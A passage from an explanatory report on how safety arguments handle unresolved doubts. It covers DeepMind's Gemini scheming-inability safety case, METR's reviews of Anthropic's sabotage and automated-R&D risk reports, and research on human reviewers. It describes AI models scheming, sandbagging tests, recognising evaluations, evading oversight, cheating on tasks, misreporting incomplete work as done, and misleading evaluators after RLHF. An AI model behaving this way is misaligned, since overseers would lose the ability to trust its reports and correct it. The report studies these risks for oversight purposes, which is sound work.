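Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these absurdities arise because the other methods use one calculation for several purposes. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound and whether the developers have dealt with every defeater. They would not accept a flawed proof as evidence that the developers had eliminated hazard 20. That claim and every claim above it would be unsupported, and nobody would calculate confidence until the developers had repaired the case. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat in the March 2026 version of their report that the method isn't susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

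This reply works for the example as given, but only because of the logical check, since the average for separate hazards would also be 0.765. The reply is less convincing for a claim that only just passes the check. Suppose reviewers accept all 21 claims as true, with 99% confidence in twenty of them and 70% in the other. The equal-weight average is 97.6%, which almost completely hides the weak claim. If the system is safe only when all 21 claims are true, and the claims are independent, the right figure is the product of the confidence figures, about 57%.

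Bloomfield and Rushby say that quantifying confidence helps reviewers find claims that are only weakly true. It can do so if reviewers look at the confidence in each claim and not just in the top-level one. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as extra warning signs, which would help reviewers find weak claims.

On the division of hazards, they consider two claims, one with 95% confidence and one with 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived because if developers split one test campaign into ten, each smaller campaign would justify less confidence. That may be true, but confidence in each part would have to fall to about 75% to bring the average back to 72.5%, and there is no reason to expect exactly that. Their method already provides a better answer, because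 it weights each claim by its share of the concern. If the ten parts share the original claim's weight, the result stays at 72.5%. In the equal-weight version, splitting a claim can still raise the average.

For the incomplete hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence that the listed hazards are gone by confidence that the list is complete. With 90% for the first and 85% for the second, the result is 76.5%. If confidence in the list's completeness were only 0.1%, the result would be 0.09%, though they would have rejected the argument long before that point. A result of 0.09% is far more sensible than 86%, but it would mean that the system is almost certainly unsafe, which a poor list of hazards doesn't show.

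In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (2025), Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues discuss a different formula, in which one could assign a probability of 50%, meaning complete ignorance, to the cases where a side-claim fails. Confidence in the system would then be about 50%. They advise against using the formula because 50% looks more precise than "we don't know".

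The reply also doesn't meet Graydon and Holloway's main demand, which was for evidence that different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, that different but acceptable arguments for one system get similar figures, and that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Agreement between assessors wouldn't be enough, since a method that always gave "medium" would produce perfect agreement. Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains worked examples but no tests of this kind. Accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential, so evidence about accidents would be especially hard to collect.

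The lack of such evidence matters less if nobody treats the figure as a verdict. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby gave little weight to the absolute values their older formulas produced for higher-level claims, and wanted them used only for comparison. Bloomfield's slides for NCC Group (2024) likewise describe the purpose as exploring trade-offs, "not deliver verdict".

Comparisons of confidence figures are most reliable within a single argument. If the drone team recalculates confidence after adding a safeguard and changes nothing else, many of the errors in its other inputs will affect both figures alike. Comparisons between two teams' arguments are less reliable, because one team might have listed three hazards and the other twenty-one.

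### Defeaters nobody has listed

In his slides *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby separates weak evidence from missing evidence. A team that ran too few tests can estimate how much doubt this leaves, but the calculation will not include any hazard or defeater the team overlooked. The drone team's 99.4% confidence in its three safeguards would be the same even if there were a fourth cause of missed aircraft that nobody had considered.

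Rushby argued in 2015 that when premises strongly suggest a conclusion without guaranteeing it, there is no effective way to measure the gap. A further premise would close it, but the developers presumably don't know what that premise is, so they would have to estimate the probability of a claim they can't state. With deductive steps, the unknown goes into a side-claim such as "this list of hazards is complete", which can have a confidence figure. That figure is a judgement about how well people searched, and it can't be derived from the defeaters they found.

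Two independent searches can give some idea of how many defeaters are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 20 defeaters, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. Together the teams have found 23, which suggests that about two are still missing.

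The estimate assumes that the teams worked separately and that every defeater was equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Teams that use the same checklist will find and miss many of the same defeaters, so the estimate will be too low. If there were ten more defeaters that neither team could have thought of, the estimate would still be 25. It is therefore safer to treat it as a minimum. Even a minimum can't be calculated from the expert review of the Large Hadron Collider case, because the experts reviewed the first team's list instead of making their own.

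Under the stricter test in Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, a search passes only if people cannot imagine new information that would change their minds. The test's reliability depends on who applies it. A reviewer can at least check who searched, what method they used, whether any of them had no stake in approval, and whether the latest search was still finding serious defeaters. If it was, the developers stopped too early, but if it wasn't, the list may be nearly complete or the searchers may have run out of ideas.

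### The dispute over false precision

Practitioners seem wary of numbers, and interviews by Diemert, Shortt and Weber help explain why. According to Barrett and colleagues, some of the 19 interviewees doubted that anyone can reliably reduce what is known about a piece of evidence to a single value, and others doubted that the results would be trustworthy. The interviews can't show how common these views are. Like the survey of 21 experts, and for the same reason, they also can't show whether the methods work.

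Graydon and Holloway worry that a number can be worse than an equally unreliable verbal judgement, because readers may trust the number more. Few of the twelve proposals specify what figure would be good enough. Without a rule for deciding, reviewers can't tell whether a result of 80% means that a system is ready for use or nowhere near ready.

Words can mislead people too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs, where the American-backed invasion of Cuba failed partly because planners interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also give an example that counts against their own position. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers were seriously worried about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

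They think numbers are most useful where some parts of a system pose more risk than others. Developers who want to save effort on a low-risk component need to judge how much confidence they would lose. A few companies already use figures internally. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes writing the same argument in two forms. External auditors got the conventional diagram they expected, while the company's own safety engineers got a Bayesian belief network because it can express doubt and weight some parts of the argument more heavily than others.

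Hafver and colleagues, most of whom work for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, object that a probability doesn't show how well anyone understood what they were estimating. A 90% based on years of data looks the same as a guessed 90%, and calculations pass both up the argument in the same way. They would call a claim true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise "uncertain". Strong knowledge means that the evidence consistently points one way after people have looked for counterevidence, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method behind it is sound.

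One test case is software that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The software finds about as many cracks in a set of test images as human experts do. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, and nobody has established whether they do. While this defeater is unresolved, the claim that the software is as good as a physical inspection remains uncertain, however good its test results are.

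This method keeps missing evidence visible up to the top claim, unlike the belief network and the averaged opinions. However, every uncertain claim has the same effect, whether the doubt is trivial or fatal, so reviewers can't tell from the result which claim to address first. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument that still contains uncertain claims. They haven't yet tested the method on a real case.

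## How have open doubts been handled in AI developers' safety arguments?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both published safety arguments that outsiders then reviewed in detail. Both stated their main conclusions in words rather than probabilities. DeepMind argued that a model could not cause severe harm, and Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low" or, more recently, "low". Readers who want to know how much doubt remains therefore have to look at the individual objections and what the developers did about them.

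### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published in May 2025. Six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on their draft near the end.

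The safety case is about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It has two parts:

- **What severe harm would take:** a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
- **What the model lacks:** Gemini 2.5 Pro is missing at least one of these abilities.

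If both parts are true, Gemini lacks something it would need, so the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first part mainly with an analogy to employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled at avoiding it. For the second part, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

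The reviewers' final list had 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Five of those ten are about oversight. A model might have some other superhuman skill, such as coding, that lets it do damage without alerting anyone. It might act faster than its overseers, or get more opportunities than an employee would. People might check it less carefully than they check employees, because it writes too much code to review or because thorough oversight costs money.

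The other five are about the tests. Both sets might be too hard, or too specific to reveal much about real sabotage. The human scores used for comparison came from very few people. On both sets, the model might also have failed for reasons other than inability, such as a poor test set-up or sandbagging (doing badly on purpose).

Phuong and colleagues called their defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean DeepMind had judged the remaining risks acceptable, but DeepMind's paper contains no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. All ten defeaters therefore count as unresolved under Assurance 2.0, rather than as residual doubts.

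Some open doubts are serious enough to change a safety argument's conclusion. If people oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees, a model could cause harm with less stealth than the most skilled humans have, so showing that Gemini is less stealthy than those humans would prove little. The reviewers suggest lowering the stealth threshold, giving evidence that oversight of AI is at least as strong as oversight of employees, or limiting the claim to a deployment with specified oversight. The last option turns the doubt into a side-claim, so the safety case no longer applies if the developer drops that oversight.

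### What the outside reviewers found

The reviewers also questioned whether a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm. It might not need much situational awareness if someone supplied the relevant facts in its instructions, and a model without stealth might openly persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore want DeepMind to show that Gemini lacks both abilities, not just one. That would protect the argument if either ability alone were enough for severe harm, but not if a model could cause such harm with neither, for example because an employee gave it far too much access by mistake.

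Whether that last possibility matters depends on what the safety case is meant to cover. The text of DeepMind's paper mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, but the top claim in its diagram rules out severe harm from a misaligned model by any route. Narrowing the claim to scheming would remove the mismatch, but someone would then have to address the other routes elsewhere.

DeepMind's analogy relies on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offer two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

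Of the two events, only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. DeepMind's paper didn't define the term, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. CrowdStrike alone refutes a claim that such harm can't happen. But both events were accidents, so they don't show how often ordinary oversight would miss deliberate sabotage.

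The reviewers weighed the test evidence in the way Assurance 2.0 recommends. They used words from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. For both stealth and situational awareness, they reached the same pair of ratings:

- **Moderate confirmation** that Gemini doesn't reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tests.
- **Weak confirmation** that Gemini lacks the ability in the form that would matter in real use.

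Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests follow the same pattern, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers think there are only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it is bad at using tools. Most of the tests cover a single session, but a deployed model might build up knowledge over many sessions. The reviewers consider only two of the five stealth tests informative.

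They then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. None of the three is an argument that Gemini will cause severe harm.

The first counter-case is about relying on behavioural tests. DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini could be sandbagging (recognising a test and deliberately failing it) but did nothing to rule this out. A sandbagging model would look the same as one that lacked the ability, so the results are only a lower limit on what Gemini can do. The reviewers also argue that tests of a system whose workings nobody can inspect can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that other industries often require for severe hazards. If so, no developer could make a sufficient case from such tests alone.

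The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind didn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. Human reviewers get tired, face time pressure and tend to trust automated systems. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. The counter-case builds on several of DeepMind's own defeaters, which suggests that DeepMind listed them without investigating them much.

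The third is that DeepMind offered evidence about the model but none about the organisation. For instance, test results for one version may not apply to the next, so the developer needs reliable control over changes. It also needs people with the authority to resist commercial pressure. Aviation and nuclear power require such evidence, but the reviewers accept that its absence reflects the state of the AI field and isn't specific to DeepMind.

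They also acknowledge that they held DeepMind's paper to the standard for a deployment decision, although it may only have been research. The evidence on this is mixed. The official description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework. If nobody used the paper to approve the model, a missing risk assessment is a much smaller failing, though readers still couldn't tell whether the paper was research or support for a deployment decision.

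The method's contribution is harder to judge. The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with bringing out the important concerns, but Bloomfield helped create it. Many of those concerns had already appeared when the six first read the safety case individually, although they had studied the method the week before. There was no comparison group, so careful readers without the method might have found most of the same problems.

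### Advice on reviewing what remains

The reviewers' main advice on residual doubt is to assess the remaining risk before reading the developer's assessment. They recommend the same order for judging how harm could occur and which parts of the argument are weakest. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias and groupthink. It also helps reviewers notice omissions, which are hard to see when they start from the developer's list.

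Developers should tell reviewers what decision the safety case supports, what system it covers, who will use the system and what would make the case invalid. DeepMind limited its case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable conditions for the case's validity. This omission is risky because developers want their products to have better planning and situational awareness, and progress on either would weaken the argument.

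The reviewers say closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it. If evidence has to stay confidential, they want developers to say that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers.

They also warn that decision-makers may have a safety case without understanding the risks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the 2026 paper that gave no confidence figure for its immature example case, proposes in its title that this understanding should be assessed too.

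### Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025

Objections to Anthropic's reports can be followed more closely over time, because the same outside organisation reviewed several of them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assess the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on misaligned goals in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They call this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". They make three general claims: the model is unreliable at very complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They then consider nine specific ways sabotage could happen.

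Bowman and colleagues chose the term "risk report" over "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, not arguing that it was below a threshold set in advance. Without a threshold, the remaining doubts can't count as residual under Assurance 2.0. Anthropic (2025) noted that its policy didn't yet require such a report for Opus 4, so no decision depended on it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unredacted draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and to further evidence that Anthropic didn't publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the report's overall conclusion and its conclusion about each of the nine routes. METR only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims, those about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

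METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably would change it. METR found no critical issues in Anthropic's pilot report, but nine minor and three significant ones were still open at the end:

- **Hidden motives:** Anthropic argued that a model would find it hard to conceal its goals without reasoning about it in writing. METR thought that training might make such concealment a habit that needs no written reasoning.
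- **Evaluation awareness:** a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out.
- **Difficulty of sabotage:** for two of the nine routes, Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the necessary actions to be so complex.

METR accepted the low rating despite these doubts because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. DeepMind's safety case gave no such reason for accepting a known doubt. But the reason for Opus 4 came from the reviewer, and it would weaken as models improved.

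An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues with Anthropic's report. Anthropic addressed many of them by revising the report. METR also raised new issues in the meantime, so the net change in the number of issues is only a rough measure of how many were addressed.

Anthropic at first stated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's written answers against what employees said in private, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the company's.

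### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, again rated the risk as very low but not negligible, this time with four general claims and eight routes to harm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts the conclusion. But METR's verdict is "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

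The main reason was evaluation awareness, which METR had raised in October. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios. METR expected models to recognise them as such and wanted Anthropic to investigate how that affects their behaviour. It also pointed to mild misbehaviour that suggested the tests weren't catching everything and might have missed worse problems. For example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous version, although it hadn't checked the two models in identical ways.

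The updated review lists six significant and nine minor issues. In one of the significant issues, METR objected that the 2026 report no longer included a condition from the 2025 report. Anthropic had stated in 2025 that its assessment depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. The condition was a side-claim that readers could check, and omitting it made the argument look simpler but did not strengthen it.

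After Anthropic revised the report between 11 February and 3 March, METR removed from its review two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already settled. METR published a list of the removed issues, but for most of them the list gives the original objection without describing the change that answered it. In those cases, readers of the review alone can't tell whether Anthropic added evidence, narrowed a claim or deleted a sentence.

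METR labelled two further issues as "resolved by private correspondence". In one case, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why, and dropped the objection after Anthropic explained. The explanation isn't in Anthropic's report. From the label, outsiders can at least see that METR closed the objection using evidence unavailable to them, and that they are relying on METR's judgement.

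METR recorded a partial answer to another objection sensibly. It had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic shared the results of an automated scan, which had failed on 4% of the tasks, though staff had done a basic check that these didn't look more worrying than the rest. METR reduced the issue from significant to minor and kept it on the list, with the 4% stated. If METR had marked the issue as resolved, the list would no longer have shown that some tasks were unscanned.

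Answering one doubt can also raise another. METR was concerned by how well Opus 4.6 had done on a test of carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic replied privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems, and a count of resolved defeaters would reflect only the first change.

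METR's agreement depended partly on evidence from after the model's release. In its summary of the first version of this review, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That is a fair reason for an outsider to accept the conclusion in March, but it can't have been a reason for Anthropic to release the model. Like the Nimrod's 30 years of service, a few weeks without major incidents also rule out only problems that would have appeared by then.

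Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, an arrangement METR hopes to end. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR reworded one minor issue to protect confidential details.

### The survey of sixteen employees, May 2026

The February 2026 Risk Report, which Anthropic describes as the first under version 3 of its safety policy, also covers the risk that AI could automate research and development. Such automation could speed up the development of dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic rated the risk as very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of this ability, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

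METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but judges the evidence for it inadequate. Several of METR's objections are undermining defeaters that target the survey. The 16 employees surveyed had to say whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low.

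Five employees initially gave a higher answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR worried that following up only with these five might have pressured them to change their minds. By May, METR had seen summaries of the conversations and no longer had reason to suspect strong pressure, but it kept the objection as a minor issue because it had seen only summaries.

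One of the five, though, had never directly answered the question again. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, Anthropic had treated an "unsupported" claim as a "false" one.

METR published two versions of the review and removed this issue from the second because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. It disclosed the removal and advised readers to use the first version, but an objection should stay on the list until someone has made the correction and the reviewer has checked it.

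METR also raised an undercutting defeater. Even if Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research, it might speed up that research enormously. If AI ran all the experiments while humans only chose the direction, the dangers Anthropic describes could still arise. Better survey answers wouldn't resolve this, because the survey asked about replacing a researcher. METR listed this as one of four significant issues and also listed three minor ones.

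METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of the issues as critical. Because METR's severity ratings depend on everything it knows at the time, an objection rated "significant" may still be enough to refute the developer's own argument.

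### What became of the objections by August 2026

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a summary table, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The table also described the misbehaviour staff had observed, the safeguards in place and the improvements the company hoped to make. One was to monitor more of the models' internal use, which METR had recommended in March. The objection was still open, but Anthropic now listed it in its own document next to the rating.

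In its next full risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a claim-by-claim review of the report, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic thought its individual claims supported "very low" but chose "low" to allow for increased uncertainty.

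This is a reasonable way to account for doubts that nobody can list. But readers can't tell how much any particular objection contributed to the change, or what evidence would justify lowering the rating again.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic was also more explicit about its own doubts than before. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be wrong in its first claim, that models are unlikely to be good at reasoning or acting covertly, and that many of its other claims would then fail too. Reviewers therefore know to check that claim first. However, Mowshowitz complains that at several points Anthropic conceded a version of an objection and then left its conclusion unchanged. If Anthropic did not weigh those objections, recording them had no effect on its argument.

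METR's objection about evaluation awareness was still in dispute. Anthropic now argued that the problem only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz replied that it would undermine them most when a model really is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters. METR might have pressed its objection in an outside review, but none accompanied the report. Since April, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request such a review, but Mowshowitz reports that it had not done so.

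Later events supported METR's doubt that Anthropic's pre-release tests would catch serious misalignment. In a later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic added tests for the behaviour in question but said that finding the most worrying behaviour before release was still difficult. METR's objection in March was about Opus 4.6, however, and the incidents may have involved other models.

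The behaviour had also been seen before. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blames the incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both of these model problems in documents that accompanied earlier models. METR had noticed something similar in Opus 4.6, which often rationalised incomplete work as "directionally correct" or "expected". METR had based one of its minor issues on this behaviour and removed that issue after the March revision, but it kept the behaviour on its list of misaligned conduct. None of those who recorded the doubt had treated it as a reason to change the overall rating.

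The August report also revealed a doubt that nobody had listed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), for eleven months a filter against biological misuse did not cover Anthropic's exchanges with contractors. The company therefore revised a rating it had given in February. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security specialist, notes that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The February rating had relied on an unstated side-claim that the filter covered all the traffic it was meant to. Better evidence that the filter worked on the traffic it screened would not have exposed the gap.

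### Does "low risk" come with a list and a reason?

The published cases do better at listing doubts than at giving reasons for accepting them.

| Safety argument | Conclusion | Who listed the open doubts? | What reason is there for accepting them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Could not cause severe harm | DeepMind listed ten, outside reviewers ten more | None |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Very low, not completely negligible | METR listed 12 | Limited abilities and experience with earlier models, according to METR |
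| Anthropic on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Very low, not negligible | METR listed 15 | Partly weeks of public use without major incidents, according to METR |
| Anthropic on automated research, reviewed May 2026 | Very low | METR listed seven | METR's own tests and months of public use |
| Anthropic on misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Anthropic noted doubts about several of its claims | Anthropic raised the rating to allow for uncertainty |

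The numbers in the third column aren't comparable, for the same reasons that any count of defeaters is unreliable. METR spent its time differently in each review, and the third review covered only one section of a report. The 15 issues for Opus 4.6, compared with 12 for Opus 4, might reflect a weaker argument or just a closer reading.

In the three cases that METR reviewed, METR itself gave the clearest reasons for accepting particular doubts. An outside reviewer can judge whether an argument is convincing, but it doesn't run the company or decide what risk the public should bear. Anthropic's team said that it largely agreed with the first review but did not endorse every concern, and that it preferred to publish its report rather than wait for consensus. To turn METR's open issues into residual doubts, Anthropic would have to state for each one whether it disagrees, plans a fix or accepts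 the risk, and why.

METR's method also has no step for assessing the combined effect of issues. A significant issue doesn't change the main conclusion by itself, but six together might, especially if several depend on the same tests. METR did say that three of the eight routes to harm for Opus 4.6 were less well supported because they all relied on Anthropic's alignment tests. If those tests are unreliable, all three are in doubt.

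The reasons for accepting a doubt can also become outdated. METR tolerated the doubt about evaluation awareness in October 2025 partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable, but by August 2026 Anthropic was assessing much stronger models. Anthropic states some conditions under which its conclusions would stop applying to new models, and these could serve as triggers for reopening a doubt. They work only if the company carries them over from one report to the next, which it failed to do with the condition about other developers using Claude.

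## How well do human evaluators notice what a safeguard leaves unresolved?

The drone's camera limit can be mistaken for a full answer to the sensor objection in three ways. A reviewer may not notice that cloud and radar clutter also confuse the sensors. She may notice but think the limit is good enough. Or she may leave the objection open, and a colleague who reads a summary two years later may assume that someone settled it. A more thorough search for defeaters would help her notice the cloud and clutter, but it wouldn't stop her from accepting a weak answer or her colleague from misreading the summary.

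Researchers have done little to measure how well people review safety arguments. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found hardly any systematic evidence on whether safety cases improve safety, let alone on which mistakes reviewers make. They add that the same is true of most safety activities, because their effects are hard to measure. The limited evidence on reviewers is mostly about whether they notice flaws.

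### Two reviewers and 45 fallacies

The most direct evidence comes from a 2006 paper by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two members of the team independently read three real safety cases and marked any reasoning that looked faulty. One case was for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, one was for a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation, and one was a preliminary case for running Europe's air traffic control as a single system. The two reviewers then met and agreed on which of the marked passages contained real fallacies.

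| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less vertical distance | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Single air traffic system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only eight of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. Either reviewer working alone would have missed at least 40% of the fallacies they found together.

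Part of the disagreement arose because the first case repeated one bad inference, which reviewer A stopped marking after a few instances and reviewer B marked every time. But even if that inference counts only once, the total found falls to 31 fallacies, and the reviewers had only five or six of them in common. The method for estimating an animal population from two catches would then give a total of 52 to 60 fallacies in the three cases.

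That estimate is probably too high. Reviewer A had more training in logic and found a wider variety of fallacies, and two people who look for different things will find fewer of the same fallacies than the method assumes. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, also points out that one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies, so nobody should expect perfect agreement. There was also no answer key. The 45 fallacies are those that two people agreed on, and they dropped one of A's objections to the waste store after discussing it.

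Several of the flaws resemble a mitigation that answers only part of an objection. In the first case, the argument gave four premises for the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one premise concerned validity, while the others stated that somebody had specified various parts of the training. In the air traffic case, both reviewers noticed that the argument covered safety inside each region but left out the handover of aircraft from one controller to another.

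Software that checks logic would not have caught these flaws. Graydon examined the kinds of fallacy the two reviewers had found and concluded that none was strictly formal, meaning detectable from the structure of the argument alone. In his fictional example, a program is given the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and it "proves" that the Desert Bank is next to a river. At least in an argument this short, a person sees immediately that "bank" has two different meanings.

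Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled follow-up trials in which students and professional engineers would try to pick out the fallacious arguments from a set. Some participants would have a list of fallacies to help them. Comparing two reviewers from the same research team shows that careful readers can disagree a great deal, but not how often a typical assessor misses a serious defeater.

A typical assessor may also work under worse conditions than Greenwell's reviewers, who read nine pages of diagrams for the first case, 22 for the second and two for the third. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. Drawing on older guidance for reviewers, they describe people who have to find the argument in the paperwork before they can criticise it, and who may end up commenting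 on the presentation instead. Authors also tend to forget that reviewers know much less about the system than they do. A reviewer who has never heard of radar clutter is unlikely to ask whether the camera limit addresses it.

### Accepting a persuasive answer

Noticing an objection helps little if the reviewer then accepts a bad reply to it. The closest experiments on this come from a different field, in which people judge answers written by AI models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after a common kind of training that rewards answers people approve of. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Some checked answers to questions about long passages of text, and others checked computer programs.

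After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had become better at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote more programs that passed the tests participants thought of but failed on other inputs.

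Those programs have a lot in common with the camera limit. A reviewer who thinks only of glare will test the drone in glare, and it will pass.

The percentages themselves don't carry over to safety arguments. The models were much weaker than those of 2026, and each task had a definite right answer that the experimenters knew. Safety reviewers often have weeks rather than minutes, and they can ask for more evidence. But nobody can tell them the right answer afterwards, so they get little chance to learn which persuasive arguments were wrong. The extra time may not help much if they spend it reconstructing the argument, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did.

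The effect of rewarding approval probably does carry over to safety case reviews. A developer who revises a safety case until the reviewer stops objecting is also working towards approval, even if everyone is honest. Some revisions will fix the system or supply missing evidence, while others will only make the argument read better. The reviewer can tell these apart by asking what changed besides the text. If AI models draft the replies, they may have had the kind of training that Wen and colleagues studied.

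In the Large Hadron Collider case, CERN's experts overturned two of the original team's three dismissals of objections, which is slight evidence that experienced people dismiss objections too readily. Three dismissals are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a reviewer with limited time might reasonably start with the dismissed objections.

### Hazard H73

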